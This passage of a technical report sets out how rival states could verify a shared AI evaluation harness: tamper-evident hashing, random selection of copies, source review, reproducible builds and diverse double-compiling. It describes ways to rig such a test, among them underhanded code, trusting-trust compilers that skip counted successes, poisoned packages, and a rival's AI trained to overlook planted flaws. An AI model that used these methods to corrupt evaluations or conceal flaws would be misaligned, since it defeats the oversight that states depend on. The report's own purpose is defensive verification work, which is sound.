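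If the equipment is cheap enough, the side that supplied it can give it away after use. *The Hash Box*, by Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, describes such a device, with parts that cost about $100. It is meant for photographs that inspectors take in a secret facility and that the host must review before release. The device reads the memory card, computes a hash for each file, sorts the hashes numerically and computes one overall hash from the sorted list. Both sides write down the result. The host then removes any sensitive photographs and hands over the rest, along with the hashes of those it removed. The inspectors can use these to recompute the overall hash and confirm that nobody has altered the photographs they received. In a trial, adding a small red circle to one picture changed the overall hash.

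After the inspection, the side that supplied the Hash Box gives it to the other side to take apart. The supplier may have been the last to handle the device before the inspection, but it would risk getting caught each time it tampered with it. An evaluation could use such a device to hash the harness before a test and the result file afterwards. The prototype has room for only a few hundred hashes, so the states would have to pack a large tool into a few archive files. They could not hand over an AI server to be taken apart in the same way, because it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and the host will not let it leave once it has held the model weights.

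The Hash Box also shows why a device's report about itself is not enough to authenticate it. A planned version would display the hash of its built-in program, but Hughes and colleagues point out that a corrupt program could just display the expected value. They therefore plan to add 32 switches, which the other side would set to a number of its choice, and the device would include that number in the calculation. The switches have more than four billion possible settings, so storing all the right answers in advance would be difficult. The team also wants to fill the unused memory with random-looking data, which would leave less room for a corrupt program.

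*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) splits the supply of a single device between the host and the monitoring party. The device has a closed side that processes secret measurements and an open side that displays only the agreed result. The host supplies the electronics of the closed side, and the monitoring party supplies the program that runs on them. Each party brings its own open side. The host can be confident that the electronics contain no hidden transmitter, because it built them. The monitoring party knows what its program is supposed to compute, and it reads the result on its own equipment.

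AI evaluations would tend to use this arrangement anyway, with the host's chips running a harness from the monitoring party or from both sides. Each party could still cheat, because the host's hardware could run the program incorrectly and the program could hide data in the agreed result. A program can hide little data in a pass rate sent at a fixed time, but a data centre full of AI chips is much harder for a rival to inspect than a neutron counter's electronics.

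### Choosing copies at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose making several copies of the tool to avoid the problem of last access. The host examines and approves all of them in private. The monitoring party then picks one at random for the inspection and takes one or more others home to dismantle. The host has therefore approved the copy used in the inspection, and the monitoring party has not been alone with it. A host that has altered some of the copies can't know which ones the monitoring party will take apart.

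Suppose there are ten copies. The monitoring party uses one, dismantles five and leaves four in storage, and its examiners recognise any altered copy they dismantle. The host's chances depend on how many it alters:

| Copies altered | Chance that the test uses an altered copy | Chance that examiners find one | Chance that the host cheats unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 78% | 9% |
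| 3 | 30% | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

If the host alters one copy, it succeeds if the monitoring party picks that copy for the test, which is a one in ten chance. If it alters five, the monitoring party picks an altered copy half the time, but the host escapes detection only if the five dismantled copies are exactly the five clean ones. There are 252 ways to choose five copies from ten, so the chance of this is 1 in 252. The host does best by altering a single copy, and even then it is five times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If it tried this in five inspections, it would have a 3% chance of never being caught.

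These figures depend on the examiners' skill. If they notice an alteration in only half of the altered copies they dismantle, a host that alters five copies cheats unnoticed about 12% of the time instead of 0.4%. Examiners also need to know what an unaltered copy looks like. In *Authentication and Certification Approach*, Warner, Tanner and colleagues (2017) tested one handheld radiation detector in the laboratory, without damaging it, to establish a baseline for judging copies in the field.

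The host must also make sure that nobody alters the chosen copy after its approval. From the moment of selection, the monitoring party must watch both that copy and the copies it takes home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical details are poorly understood.

Random selection is useful for hardware because nobody can easily prove that two devices are identical, and because a device that examiners have dismantled is no longer fit for use. Files have neither problem. Each state can keep a copy of the harness and study it for months, then compare its hash with that of the copy on the test machine. If the hashes match, it doesn't matter who handled the files last. Comparing hashes catches every altered copy, while sampling in the example misses half the cases in which the host alters only one. Sampling also wouldn't help against a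 flaw in the original file, because all ten copies would contain it and five teams of examiners would be reading the same code.

The comparison covers only what goes into the hash. Vavrek and colleagues give the example of a program that loads a library chosen by a setting stored outside the program. If the two states hash the program but not the setting or the library, the host can swap the library and the hash will still match. The states need to hash the complete contents of the disk, on a device that both trust. The processor, memory and network card have no hash, so the states would have to use random selection for those. The host could offer ten servers that have never held its weights, and the monitoring party could choose one for the test and examine five others.

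## Reviewing the source code

Once two states hold identical copies of the harness, their engineers can read its source code to check that it has the functions they agreed on and no others, a goal Brotz explains in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. Comparing source code with written requirements leaves room for doubt, unlike comparing hashes, and Brotz notes that many of the tools for it are still research projects or do not exist. Arms control has no settled procedure for the task either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, said that there were no standards for writing or reviewing such code when it announced the result of a programming contest on the problem in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

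### How a joint review could run

American laboratories had drafted guidelines by 2001, when Russia was due to build the instruments that US inspectors would use to check plutonium stored at Mayak. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) calls for comments that explain every operation or equation, and forbids unused code, unused variables and self-modifying code. Under the guidelines, the supplier also provides its compilers and build instructions so that reviewers can build the program themselves and compare it with the one delivered.

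For the harness, each state would have its own engineers read the code at home with their own scanning tools. If the review also covers software the host considers secret, such as its inference software, the monitoring party's engineers would probably have to read it in a guarded room on the host's premises. The two teams would then meet, and the programmers would explain the most dangerous passages line by line, including all code that computes or outputs the score and all code that reads something the host can influence. Geelhood and colleagues warn that even the time between two presses of a button could activate a hidden switch. In a data centre, the host controls possible triggers such as the clock, the file names, the number of processors and the model's answers.

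The teams also need a way to settle objections. They could agree that the programmers rewrite any passage that either team still objects to, since rewriting is often easier than arguing. A state that wanted to delay testing could then keep objecting, so the agreement would need a deadline. After the deadline, the teams would keep using the last version they both approved, though during the first review there would be no earlier version to fall back on.

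Suppose a reviewer looking for deliberate tricks covers 100 lines an hour and can concentrate for four hours a day. One person would need 125 days to read the harness's 50,000 lines. If two people in each state read every line, each state needs 250 person-days, so a team of twelve could finish in about a month. If the 400 outside components average 20,000 lines each, they contain 8 million lines, and reading them in the same way would take each state 40,000 person-days, or about 180 years of one person's work. Removing one average component would reduce each state's work by 100 person-days.

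These rates are assumptions, but no plausible rate would make it practical to review the components. In *Authentication Procedures*, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) expect the cost of authentication to rise faster than confidence, which never reaches 100%. For commercial products with many customers, they suggest a "blind buy", in which the seller doesn't know that the copy is for an inspection. The states could similarly download common components from public sources. This would protect them from a version altered for them alone, but not from a flaw in the version everyone receives.

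### Britain's review of Huawei's code

Britain has tried source code review on a large scale. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telecoms networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the government vetted its staff of about 40 to the level required of intelligence officers. From 2014 an Oversight Board assessed the centre's competence and independence. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a dispute, a power that rival states would be unlikely to give either side.

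Other arrangements at Huawei's British review centre would suit an AI agreement better. Both British security officials and Huawei's headquarters had to approve the building where the reviewers kept the source code. Accountants checked every year that headquarters was not interfering. The centre normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the network operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect itself first, as it did in 2019. States that share a harness would also need a rule on disclosing flaws, because one state could use a flaw it kept secret to attack the other.

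The reviewers found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in one year, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019*. One version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. The next version of the base station software had only six complete copies, but apparently still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

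Some of the code was also misleading. Huawei required programmers to copy data in memory using safe functions, which check that the data fits. In some cases, a short instruction elsewhere in the code redefined a safe function's name so that it called the unsafe version. A reviewer who saw the safe name would have assumed that the program made the check. The board thought some developers might be actively hiding bad practice.

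The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further and said the report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. The report could not support that conclusion, because the centre was still unable to show that the code it read was the code running in British networks.

| Year | Attempts to match the source code to the product |
|---|---|
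| 2011 | The first attempt fails because Huawei has sent only part of the source code |
| 2016 | Huawei rejects the centre's criticism of how it builds its software, but promises in December to send all the code |
| 2017 | Huawei resends the code, and the new packages contain more of it |
| 2018 | One product can be rebuilt reliably, but no British operator can use that version; work on three others exposes wider faults |
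| 2019 | The centre matches eight builds |
| 2020 | Huawei again supplies matching products for eight builds, and has promised the same for all products sold to British carriers from December |

Missing code explains only the early failures. Huawei built its software on machines that still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers could produce different programs from the same source code, or changed their output according to settings on the machine. The centre could not easily recreate these conditions, even though it was trying to show only that its build was equivalent to Huawei's, not identical. Even after the successes of 2019, the board's *Annual Report 2020* describes matching builds as a special project for Britain, not a normal result of Huawei's process. Huawei also supplied five versions of one 5G base station to four operators, which gave the reviewers more code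 to read. The products were so large that the reviewers could cover them only with automated tools.

Finding flaws in Huawei's software did not ensure that its later products were good. The *Annual Report 2021* states that Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but that the quality of its software had not improved overall. In 2019, while repairing one set of flaws, Huawei added a command that switched off protective checks. In July 2020 the government advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products, because US sanctions were forcing the company to change its components and the NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for the products. The government has since closed the oversight committee, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

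States that write a new harness can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on one version and a clean build process at the start. But they would lack Britain's leverage. British operators could buy from other suppliers, and the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair equipment already in use. A monitoring party that objects to the host's code can only refuse to rely on the test.

### A flaw hidden in 66 lines

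Huawei's reviewers mostly found careless work. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers deliberately write code in the C language that looks innocent but misbehaves. The 2015 task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was to write a program for an information barrier that compares a warhead's radiation spectrum with a reference spectrum and outputs yes or no. Entrants had to make it output yes for a fake warhead under conditions the host could arrange. Entries earned more points if the flaw, once discovered, could pass as an honest mistake.

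*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entrants. *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) presents the winning program, which is 66 lines long. The program uses a standard method of comparing spectra, and its trick depends on two definitions of "float_t", the name of a number type. One file defines it as an eight-byte number. Another file uses the definition from C's standard mathematics library, which makes it a four-byte number. Neither file contains both definitions, so the compiler detects no conflict.

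The first file therefore passes on a list of eight-byte numbers, and the second reads it as a list of four-byte numbers. This has two effects:

- The second file reads only the first half of the spectrum, because it expects the list to take up half as much memory.
- It reads each radiation count as two numbers. One is zero and does no harm. The other is a heavily compressed version of the count: 10 becomes about 2.6 and 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

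To cheat, the host removes most of the nuclear material but leaves a little so that the compressed spectrum still resembles the reference. It then adds another radioactive source that shows up only in the second half of the spectrum. This source raises the total radiation enough to pass the program's first check but does not affect the comparison that follows.

Other entrants used the computer itself as the trigger. One program gave false matches if somebody set the clock back during a measurement, and a change in the number of processors could set off two others. Inspection experts told the judges that they could not rule out such tampering, because the host has physical custody of the machine, as it does in an AI data centre. A harness could hide a similar mismatch if one file gave a time limit in seconds and another read it as milliseconds.

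The contest proved that such tricks are possible, but it did not measure how often determined reviewers would miss them. Automated tools can catch this one by comparing the definitions in different files.

### Numbers that nobody has explained

Reviewers may understand every instruction and still not know why the code contains a particular number. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006, depends on two such constants, P and Q, which are points on a curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the result. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number to produce its output, and multiplies P by the same number to produce the next secret number.

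In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants could have made P a known multiple of Q. Multiplying an output by that known number reveals the next secret, which makes everything the generator will produce predictable from about 32 bytes of output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened suspicions that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a backdoor. In 2012 somebody secretly replaced Q in Juniper Networks firewalls, and the company did not disclose the tampering until December 2015. A harness with a rigged generator could let one state decrypt the other's secret tasks.

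Unexplained numbers can also be harmless. The NSA supplied the "seeds" behind widely used elliptic curves in a US standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a backdoor there too. In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, announced a bounty for finding where the seeds came from. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that the seeds' origin was ordinary.

The states can avoid a dispute of this kind by generating constants together. Each state picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it. After both hashes have been exchanged, the states reveal their numbers, and the program combines them. The hashes prevent either state from changing its number after seeing the other's. Constants that cannot be random, such as time limits, need a written reason.

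### A small core and formal proof

Reviewers can read the critical code more carefully if there is less of it. Geelhood and colleagues want one small module alone to control the pass and fail lights. The module also sets the time at which they light up, so that the delay reveals nothing, and it uses no outside libraries. Reviewers then search the rest of the program for any other code that could reach the lights.

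In the invented agreement, a core of perhaps 2,000 lines could pass tasks to the model, enforce the limits, mark the answers and release the pass rate. Ten people in each state could read every line in only 50 person-days per state. The remaining 48,000 lines and the 400 components would run in separate compartments, without access to the weights or the score. They could still spoil a test, for example by crashing the practice computer that the model is attacking, which the core would correctly record as a failure. The compartments also depend on the layers beneath them, including the operating system. Geelhood and colleagues considered operating systems generally impossible to authenticate and preferred to do without one, but a server full of AI chips needs one.

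Choosing a suitable programming language also helps. Rust, for example, normally prevents the memory errors that were common in Huawei's code, and its compiler would reject Åkesson's mismatch, though no language prevents a programmer from writing the wrong time limit. The states could also ban features that let a program create new code while it runs.

Besides reading the code of the core, the states could demand a formal proof, which shows mathematically that the code meets its specification for every possible input. Such a proof would cover triggers that tests miss. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published one for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took around 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. A proof of this kind also cannot reveal errors in the specification.

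AI is making long proofs much easier to produce. If the AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. At the speed assumed above, one person would need about 11 years to read a million-line proof about the core, but nobody would have to. A state could accept a proof written by its rival's AI if it trusts the checking program and has carefully read the statement that the proof establishes. The proof would also need an exact description of how the core's programming language behaves.

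### Trusting a rival's AI as a reviewer

AI can also search the code that nobody has time to read or prove correct. But most flaws in ordinary software are probably accidental, so an AI's success at finding them is weak evidence that it can find flaws deliberately designed to look harmless.

A state has reason to use a rival's AI model to look for flaws in the code, because its own engineers can check any flaw the model reports. If the model reports none, the code may be clean, but the model may also have missed something, or its developers may have deliberately trained it to overlook certain kinds of flaw. Nobody can read a model's weights like source code to find out. The state would therefore need to run its own model, or one from a country it trusts, before treating a lack of reported flaws as any reassurance that the code is clean.

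Brotz proposes a way to measure how well a review method works. One organisation makes secret changes to a design, and another tries to find them without knowing which copies are altered. The results show how often the method catches a change and how often it raises a false alarm. A state could test its own AI this way before relying on it. The test is less useful for a rival's AI, which could find every planted flaw and still not report the one flaw its developers want to protect.

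## Building the program so that both sides get the same file

Even a careful review of the harness's source code protects neither state if somebody adds malicious code while turning that source into a program. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes such an attack on ultralytics, a widely used package for analysing images. Attackers hijacked the package's automated build process and hid a cryptocurrency miner in the files that users downloaded. Comparing a compiled program directly with its source is rarely practical, because modern compilers rearrange code heavily to make it faster.

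The states can instead repeat the build and compare the results. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition: a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. Without a reproducible build, the states would have the same problem as Huawei's British reviewers, who for years had source code that nobody could match to the product.

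### Why two honest builds differ

A build picks up details of the machine and the moment, and one different byte changes the whole hash. Judging by hashes alone, two honest builds can look as different as an honest one and a corrupt one. Developers have to remove the causes one by one:

| Cause | How it changes the file | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Tools write the current date and time into the program or its package | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a date that many tools will use instead of the clock, to the time of the last source change |
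| File order | Different disks list the same files in different orders, and the packing tool follows the list | Sort the list first |
| Paths | The program records the folder in which the build took place | Build in a folder with an agreed name, or have the compiler leave the path out |
| Parallel work | Several processes finish in a different order each time and number their parts accordingly | Number the parts by a fixed rule, or run that step as a single process |
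| Compiler version | A newer compiler chooses different machine instructions | Fix the compiler and every other build tool by hash |
| Floating components | A request for the latest version fetches different code next week | Fix every component by version and hash |
| Leftovers | Logs, caches and machine identifiers end up in the finished package | Delete them before packing |

Timestamps are the best-known reason that two builds of the same program differ, but fixing them removes only some of the mismatches. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages for Nix, a system that builds each program in an isolated environment from a precise recipe. Build dates caused about 15% of the mismatches. According to *Nix* (2026), a later paper on the same system, recorded environment settings and build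 identifiers caused 2.2% each, and descriptions of the machine caused another 1.3%. Developers have to track down most of the rest case by case.

Parallel work can affect builds of AI software too. Courtès, a developer of the Guix software distribution, found that two builds of NNPACK, a library of neural-network routines, gave different names to the same internal parts. He suspected that the build generated the parts in parallel and numbered them in the order they were generated.

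### Building separately and signing only a match

With these causes under control, the two states can build the harness together without sharing a machine:

1. They agree on the hashes of the source code, the compiler, every component and the build instructions. The source includes the build scripts, since the 2024 backdoor in the compression library xz started from one.
2. Each state builds the program at home, on its own machines, with no network connection.
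3. They exchange the hashes of the results.
4. If the hashes differ, neither state signs. They exchange the files and compare them with a tool such as diffoscope, which unpacks archives inside archives and shows where the contents differ. Then they remove the cause and build again.
5. If the hashes match, each state signs the hash with its own key. The test machine runs only a file that carries both signatures.

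Version labels would not be precise enough for the first step. When Dietrich and White tried to produce version 1.5.2 of the freezegun package with a rebuilding tool, the tool used source code from just before the version number changed and produced version 1.5.1. Someone can also move a label to different code after publication, which isn't possible with a hash.

Each state relies on its own build, so neither has to trust the other's machines. A state that wants to delay testing could still falsely claim that the files don't match. It would have to hand over a file to support the claim, and a neutral third country could repeat the build to check which file the instructions produce.

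Software projects already use parts of this procedure. Reproducible Builds (2026), which helps developers make builds repeatable, describes a demonstration in which a computer installs a package only after enough independent rebuilders have confirmed it. The same update covers DevGuard, a security project whose developers build its software on both GitHub's servers and a German government platform, then compare the hashes. LWN, a Linux news site, reported an early plan for Debian developers to sign a build record only if they had reproduced the package exactly.

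A mismatch is sometimes worth investigating because it can reveal another problem. In one case from August 2025, developers found a problem with the security rules of AppArmor, which limits what Linux programs may do, because a program had stopped being reproducible (Reproducible Builds, 2025).

### A compiler that infects its successors

If both states build the harness with the same corrupt copy of a compiler, they will get the same corrupt harness, the hashes will match, and both will sign.

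Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture how such a compiler could survive even a full review of its own source code. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who had published it ten years earlier. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler processes the program that checks passwords at login, this code inserts a back door.
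2. The attacker adds a second piece of code. Whenever the compiler processes its own source, this piece inserts both additions.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source with a clean compiler, which produces a corrupt compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source and installs the corrupt compiler as the official one.
5. Other people compile the clean source with the official compiler. It recognises its own source and puts both additions back, so the new compiler is corrupt too.

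From then on, nobody can find the attack by reading source code, and recompiling everything doesn't remove it. Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, and the group never noticed. He had also altered the disassembler, a tool for examining compiled programs, to hide the inserted code.

In the invented agreement, the attacker would target the function that counts solved tasks, not the login program. An instruction to skip every tenth success would turn 110 solved tasks into 99, just below the threshold. Writing the harness in Python would not prevent this, because a corrupt compiler could plant the same trick in the Python interpreter.

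Criminals have used simpler versions of this attack. In 2009 the Win32.Induc virus, which Wheeler describes, infected installations of the Delphi compiler, and every program compiled with them then carried the virus. In 2015 a tampered compiler, XcodeGhost, put malicious code into some 4,000 apps in Apple's store, according to LWN.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler from a different origin. It needs five symbols:

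| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The suspect compiler, as a compiled program |
| sA | The source code from which cA supposedly comes |
| sP | The source code of cA's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced cA; often an older version of sA |
| cT | The trusted compiler |
| c(s, x) | The program that results when compiler x compiles source s |

The check itself has two compilations and a comparison:

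- stage 1 = c(sP, cT)
- stage 2 = c(sA, stage 1)
- compare stage 2 with cA, bit for bit

Many compilers are their own parents, so sP and sA are the same. The question is then whether c(sA, c(sA, cT)) equals cA.

The stage 1 program will not be identical to the parent compiler, because cT chooses different machine instructions. But both programs come from the source sP, so they should do the same job. For example, two compilers will turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into two different files, but both files will print 4. Similarly, stage 1 and a parent with no hidden additions should produce exactly the same bytes when they compile sA. If the parent contained a hidden addition that is missing from sP, it passed the addition on to cA. Stage 1 lacks that addition, so stage 2 will differ from cA.

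The method rests on several assumptions:

- The trusted compiler, the machines and the comparison tool contain nothing malicious that affects this particular check. They may be slow, and they may even be malicious in other ways.
- The trusted compiler understands the programming language as sP uses it, including any non-standard features.
- The compiler that sP describes always gives the same output for the same input.
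- The people who run the check have the right versions of sA and sP.

Wheeler proves formally that if the assumptions hold, a match means that cA corresponds to its source. The source itself could still be harmful, so reviewers have to read sA, and sP as well if it is different. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it could come from a corrupt suspect compiler, but also from a timestamp, a bug in the trusted compiler or the wrong source version.

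For this reason Wheeler recommends first using the original parent to repeat the build that supposedly produced cA. A corrupt compiler can pass this test, but if an honest one fails it, the testers don't yet control everything that goes into the build. Wheeler applied the full method to a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large compiler in everyday use. The method exposed the corrupted compiler, and GCC passed only after many attempts that failed for innocent reasons.

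### Two states with a compiler each

The word "trusted" would normally be a problem between rivals, but the two states don't have to trust the same compiler. Suppose they want to build the harness with a copy of GCC, called G, which is its own parent and has source code s. State A brings compiler TA and state B brings TB. At home, each runs the check with its own compiler:

- A computes RA = c(s, c(s, TA))
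- B computes RB = c(s, c(s, TB))

| Outcome | What may explain it | What the states do |
|---|---|---|
| RA, RB and G are identical | G matches its source, unless all three compilers hide the same addition | Accept G |
| RA and RB are identical, G differs | G is corrupt, or somebody built it with other settings | Discard G and use the common result |
| RA equals G, RB differs | G and TA share a hidden addition, or TB is corrupt or faulty, or B's set-up differs | Compare the files and repeat with a third compiler |
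| All three differ | Probably an uncontrolled detail, such as the date | Repeat the original build, remove the cause, and start again |

State B never has to examine TA. If A has rigged TA so that a corrupt G passes, B's own result will differ from G. A could defeat this check only by corrupting TB as well. Wheeler points out that the trusted compiler can be secret and unpublished, which would make it very hard for an attacker to corrupt in advance. The compiler doesn't need to be fast or full-featured, because it only has to compile one program correctly.

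The first outcome is less reassuring if TA and TB have a common ancestor. Many commercial compilers are modified versions of GCC or LLVM, another open-source family. If somebody corrupted an early compiler from which TA, TB and G all descend, all three could carry the same hidden addition, and the results would match. The attack would have to survive years of changes in each branch, still recognise the source s, and insert the same bytes in every case. That would be difficult but perhaps possible for a state that had planned it long ago. A shared ancestor hides only attacks that began with it, so if A corrupted TA after the branches had separated, B's check would still reveal it.

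The states can reduce this risk by choosing compilers from different families. They can also repeat the check on a different kind of processor, or with a very old compiler, which is unlikely to contain a trigger for code written decades later.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Another compiler built the trusted compiler, so each state may wonder which compiler that was, and which one built it in turn. Guix, a system for building and installing software, starts this chain from a program small enough to check by hand. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* reports that more than 22,000 packages now trace back to a 357-byte program.

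The program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F) into bytes. Its own source is a text file of 714 such digits with comments. Anyone can remove the comments, convert the digits and confirm that they have the program, and Guix therefore counts it as source code. Each program then builds a slightly more capable one:

1. Hex0 builds hex1, a better converter.
2. Hex1 leads to a few small tools that translate simple instructions into machine code.
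3. These tools build M2-Planet, which compiles a simple form of the C language.
4. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler.
5. Mes builds the small C compiler tcc, which starts the usual route to GCC.

At an earlier stage of the project, Guix still depended on about 120 MB of ready-made programs, half of what it had needed before. The "almost" in the title of LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) is still fair, because a ready-made program directs the build, and the build also needs a working operating system and processor.

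The build could instead start from a Unix shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Laurent Huberdeau's compiler pnut can build itself and tcc from readable source with any standard shell (Reproducible Builds, 2026). Programmers have written many shells independently, so two states could start from different ones and compare the results.

With Guix's method, each state would type in the 714 digits, run the chain on its own machines and compare hashes with the other after every step. Neither would have to accept a compiled program from its rival. They would still have to trust the source code at each step, and GCC's alone has millions of lines. The resulting compiler could serve as the trusted compiler for both states. Their builds would then share a common origin, but both states could read everything that went into it.

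### How much software already passes

Debian and NixOS, two versions of Linux, are now close to fully reproducible. Ordinary Python packages and container images (bundles that hold a program and everything it needs to run) are far behind.

| Software | Share that rebuilds identically | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, packages for standard PC and server processors | 97.2% (May 2026) | Levsen |
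| Debian's next release, packages that are the same file for every type of processor | 98.3% (May 2026) | Levsen |
| Debian's current release, standard processors | 95.6% (May 2026) | Levsen |
| Nix packages, on which NixOS is built | 69% to 91% (2017 to 2023) | Malka and colleagues |
| Nix packages, later study | Up to 93% (2024) | Reproducible Builds |
| Python packages without compiled parts | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool (2026) | Dietrich and White |
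| Container images from GitHub | 2.7% as they stand, 21% with fixed timestamps (2026) | Solarin |

Since May 2026, Debian has blocked new packages that cannot be reproduced, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from its next release (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Developers can ask for exceptions. Levsen's figures come from a service that repeats Debian's original build as closely as possible. A second Debian service deliberately varies the build conditions, and Reproducible Builds reports a reproducibility rate of 95.4% there for the next release on standard processors. Gevers considers the first test the one that matters to users. It also suits the two states better because they can agree on the build conditions, though the second, harsher test would help them find hidden causes of differences early.

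If the harness's 400 outside components came from Debian's next release, about 11 would fail to match. If they were typical Python packages, just over 40 would match, because the tools that Dietrich and White used could not rebuild a third or more of the packages. Most of the differences they found were trivial. For example, a package's description file records which tool built it, and another file lists the hash of every file in the package, so a change to the description file also changes the list.

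Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores such differences by fixed rules and records which rules it applied. When the rebuilding tools had started from the right source, the program raised the share of acceptable rebuilds to 60.2% with one tool and 78.9% with the other. Rival states should be more cautious about relying on it, because someone could hide a change in any difference that a rule ignores. They can do better by writing one recipe together, building everything from source and ignoring the published files. They would then not have to guess how strangers had built each package, as the rebuilding tools did.

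The figures for containers are low partly because developers had not tried to make their builds repeatable. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) found that 1,123 of 2,000 GitHub projects could still produce an image, and built each image twice on the same system. Even with fixed timestamps, 78.7% of the pairs differed, often because of logs, caches and components without a fixed version. One example is an image that packages llama-cpp-python, which runs language models, on top of Nvidia's software. Solarin's suggested repairs for it mostly delete leftover files.

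### Where the AI software stops the chain

Nobody appears to have published a rebuild rate for PyTorch, the most widely used library for running neural networks, or for the inference servers that depend on it. Dietrich and White left out packages with compiled parts, which include most of the important AI libraries, because neither of their tools builds them. However, *SoK* (2025), a review of research on Python and similar languages, cites one study that found packages with compiled parts were no less reproducible than others.

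The main obstacle is code that chip makers don't publish. *Source build pytorch showing different result than prebuilt pytorch*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, includes the log of a build from source. The build links PyTorch to prebuilt Nvidia libraries such as cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and cuDNN, which performs other neural-network operations.

| Layer | Can both states rebuild it? |
|---|---|
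| Harness, Python interpreter, Linux | Yes, with some work |
| PyTorch and the inference server's own code | Probably, but nobody has published a rate |
| Nvidia's libraries and its compiler for AI chips | No, because Nvidia keeps most of the source code secret |
| Nvidia's driver | Only the part that runs inside the Linux kernel |
| Firmware in the chips | No |

Diverse double-compiling can't help with Nvidia's compiler, because the method needs the source code. The states could each download the libraries from Nvidia's public site and compare hashes. A match would show that neither had received a special version, but both would still depend on Nvidia and on the government that has power over it. AMD publishes the source of most of its equivalent software, so a test on AMD chips would leave less code that the states couldn't check, though the firmware is still closed.

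A vendor might agree to prove where its files come from without showing its rivals the source code. Reproducible Builds' *2026-05* (2026) describes builds inside a protected virtual machine that anyone can identify by its hash. The vendor sends the source code encrypted, and the owner of the computer never sees it. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus proposed another method, in which the compiler produces a mathematical proof that it turned particular source code into a particular program. Both methods could show that a file came from source code with a certain hash, but someone both states trust would still have to read that code.

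The closed libraries can do less damage if the states keep them away from the scoring. The harness core does not need an AI chip, so the states can build it entirely from source and run it on a separate machine that exchanges only text with the model. A corrupt Nvidia library could still copy the model's weights or weaken its answers, but it could not change how the harness scores those answers. The host already risks having its weights copied if it runs its models on Nvidia's software. The monitoring party has more reason to worry about weakened answers, especially if Nvidia is subject to the host's government.

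## Fixing and recording every component

Two states can build identical copies of the harness only if they start from identical components. Programmers usually fetch outside components from a public store such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). A request without a version number gets the newest version, so states that make the same request at different times may get different versions. Programmers can instead *pin* a component, which means fixing the choice in advance, to a version number, such as 1.0.9, or to the hash of one exact file.

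A version number is the weaker of the two because the component's owner, or anyone who breaks into the owner's account, can often point it to a different file. More than 23,000 projects used the small program tj-actions/changed-files in their automated builds when attackers pointed most of its version labels to malicious code in March 2025. A year later attackers did the same to the security scanner Trivy, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM is an open-source program that sends requests to many companies' AI models through one interface, and an evaluation harness could easily depend on it. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the labels "latest" and "main-stable" on LiteLLM's container images pointed to malicious copies for more than two hours.

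A *lock file* lists every component with its version and its hash. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that "pip freeze", a common command that lists only names and versions, does not produce one. Suppose the harness uses httpx, a real Python library, to send tasks to the model. Part of its lock file might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
httpx==0.28.1 \
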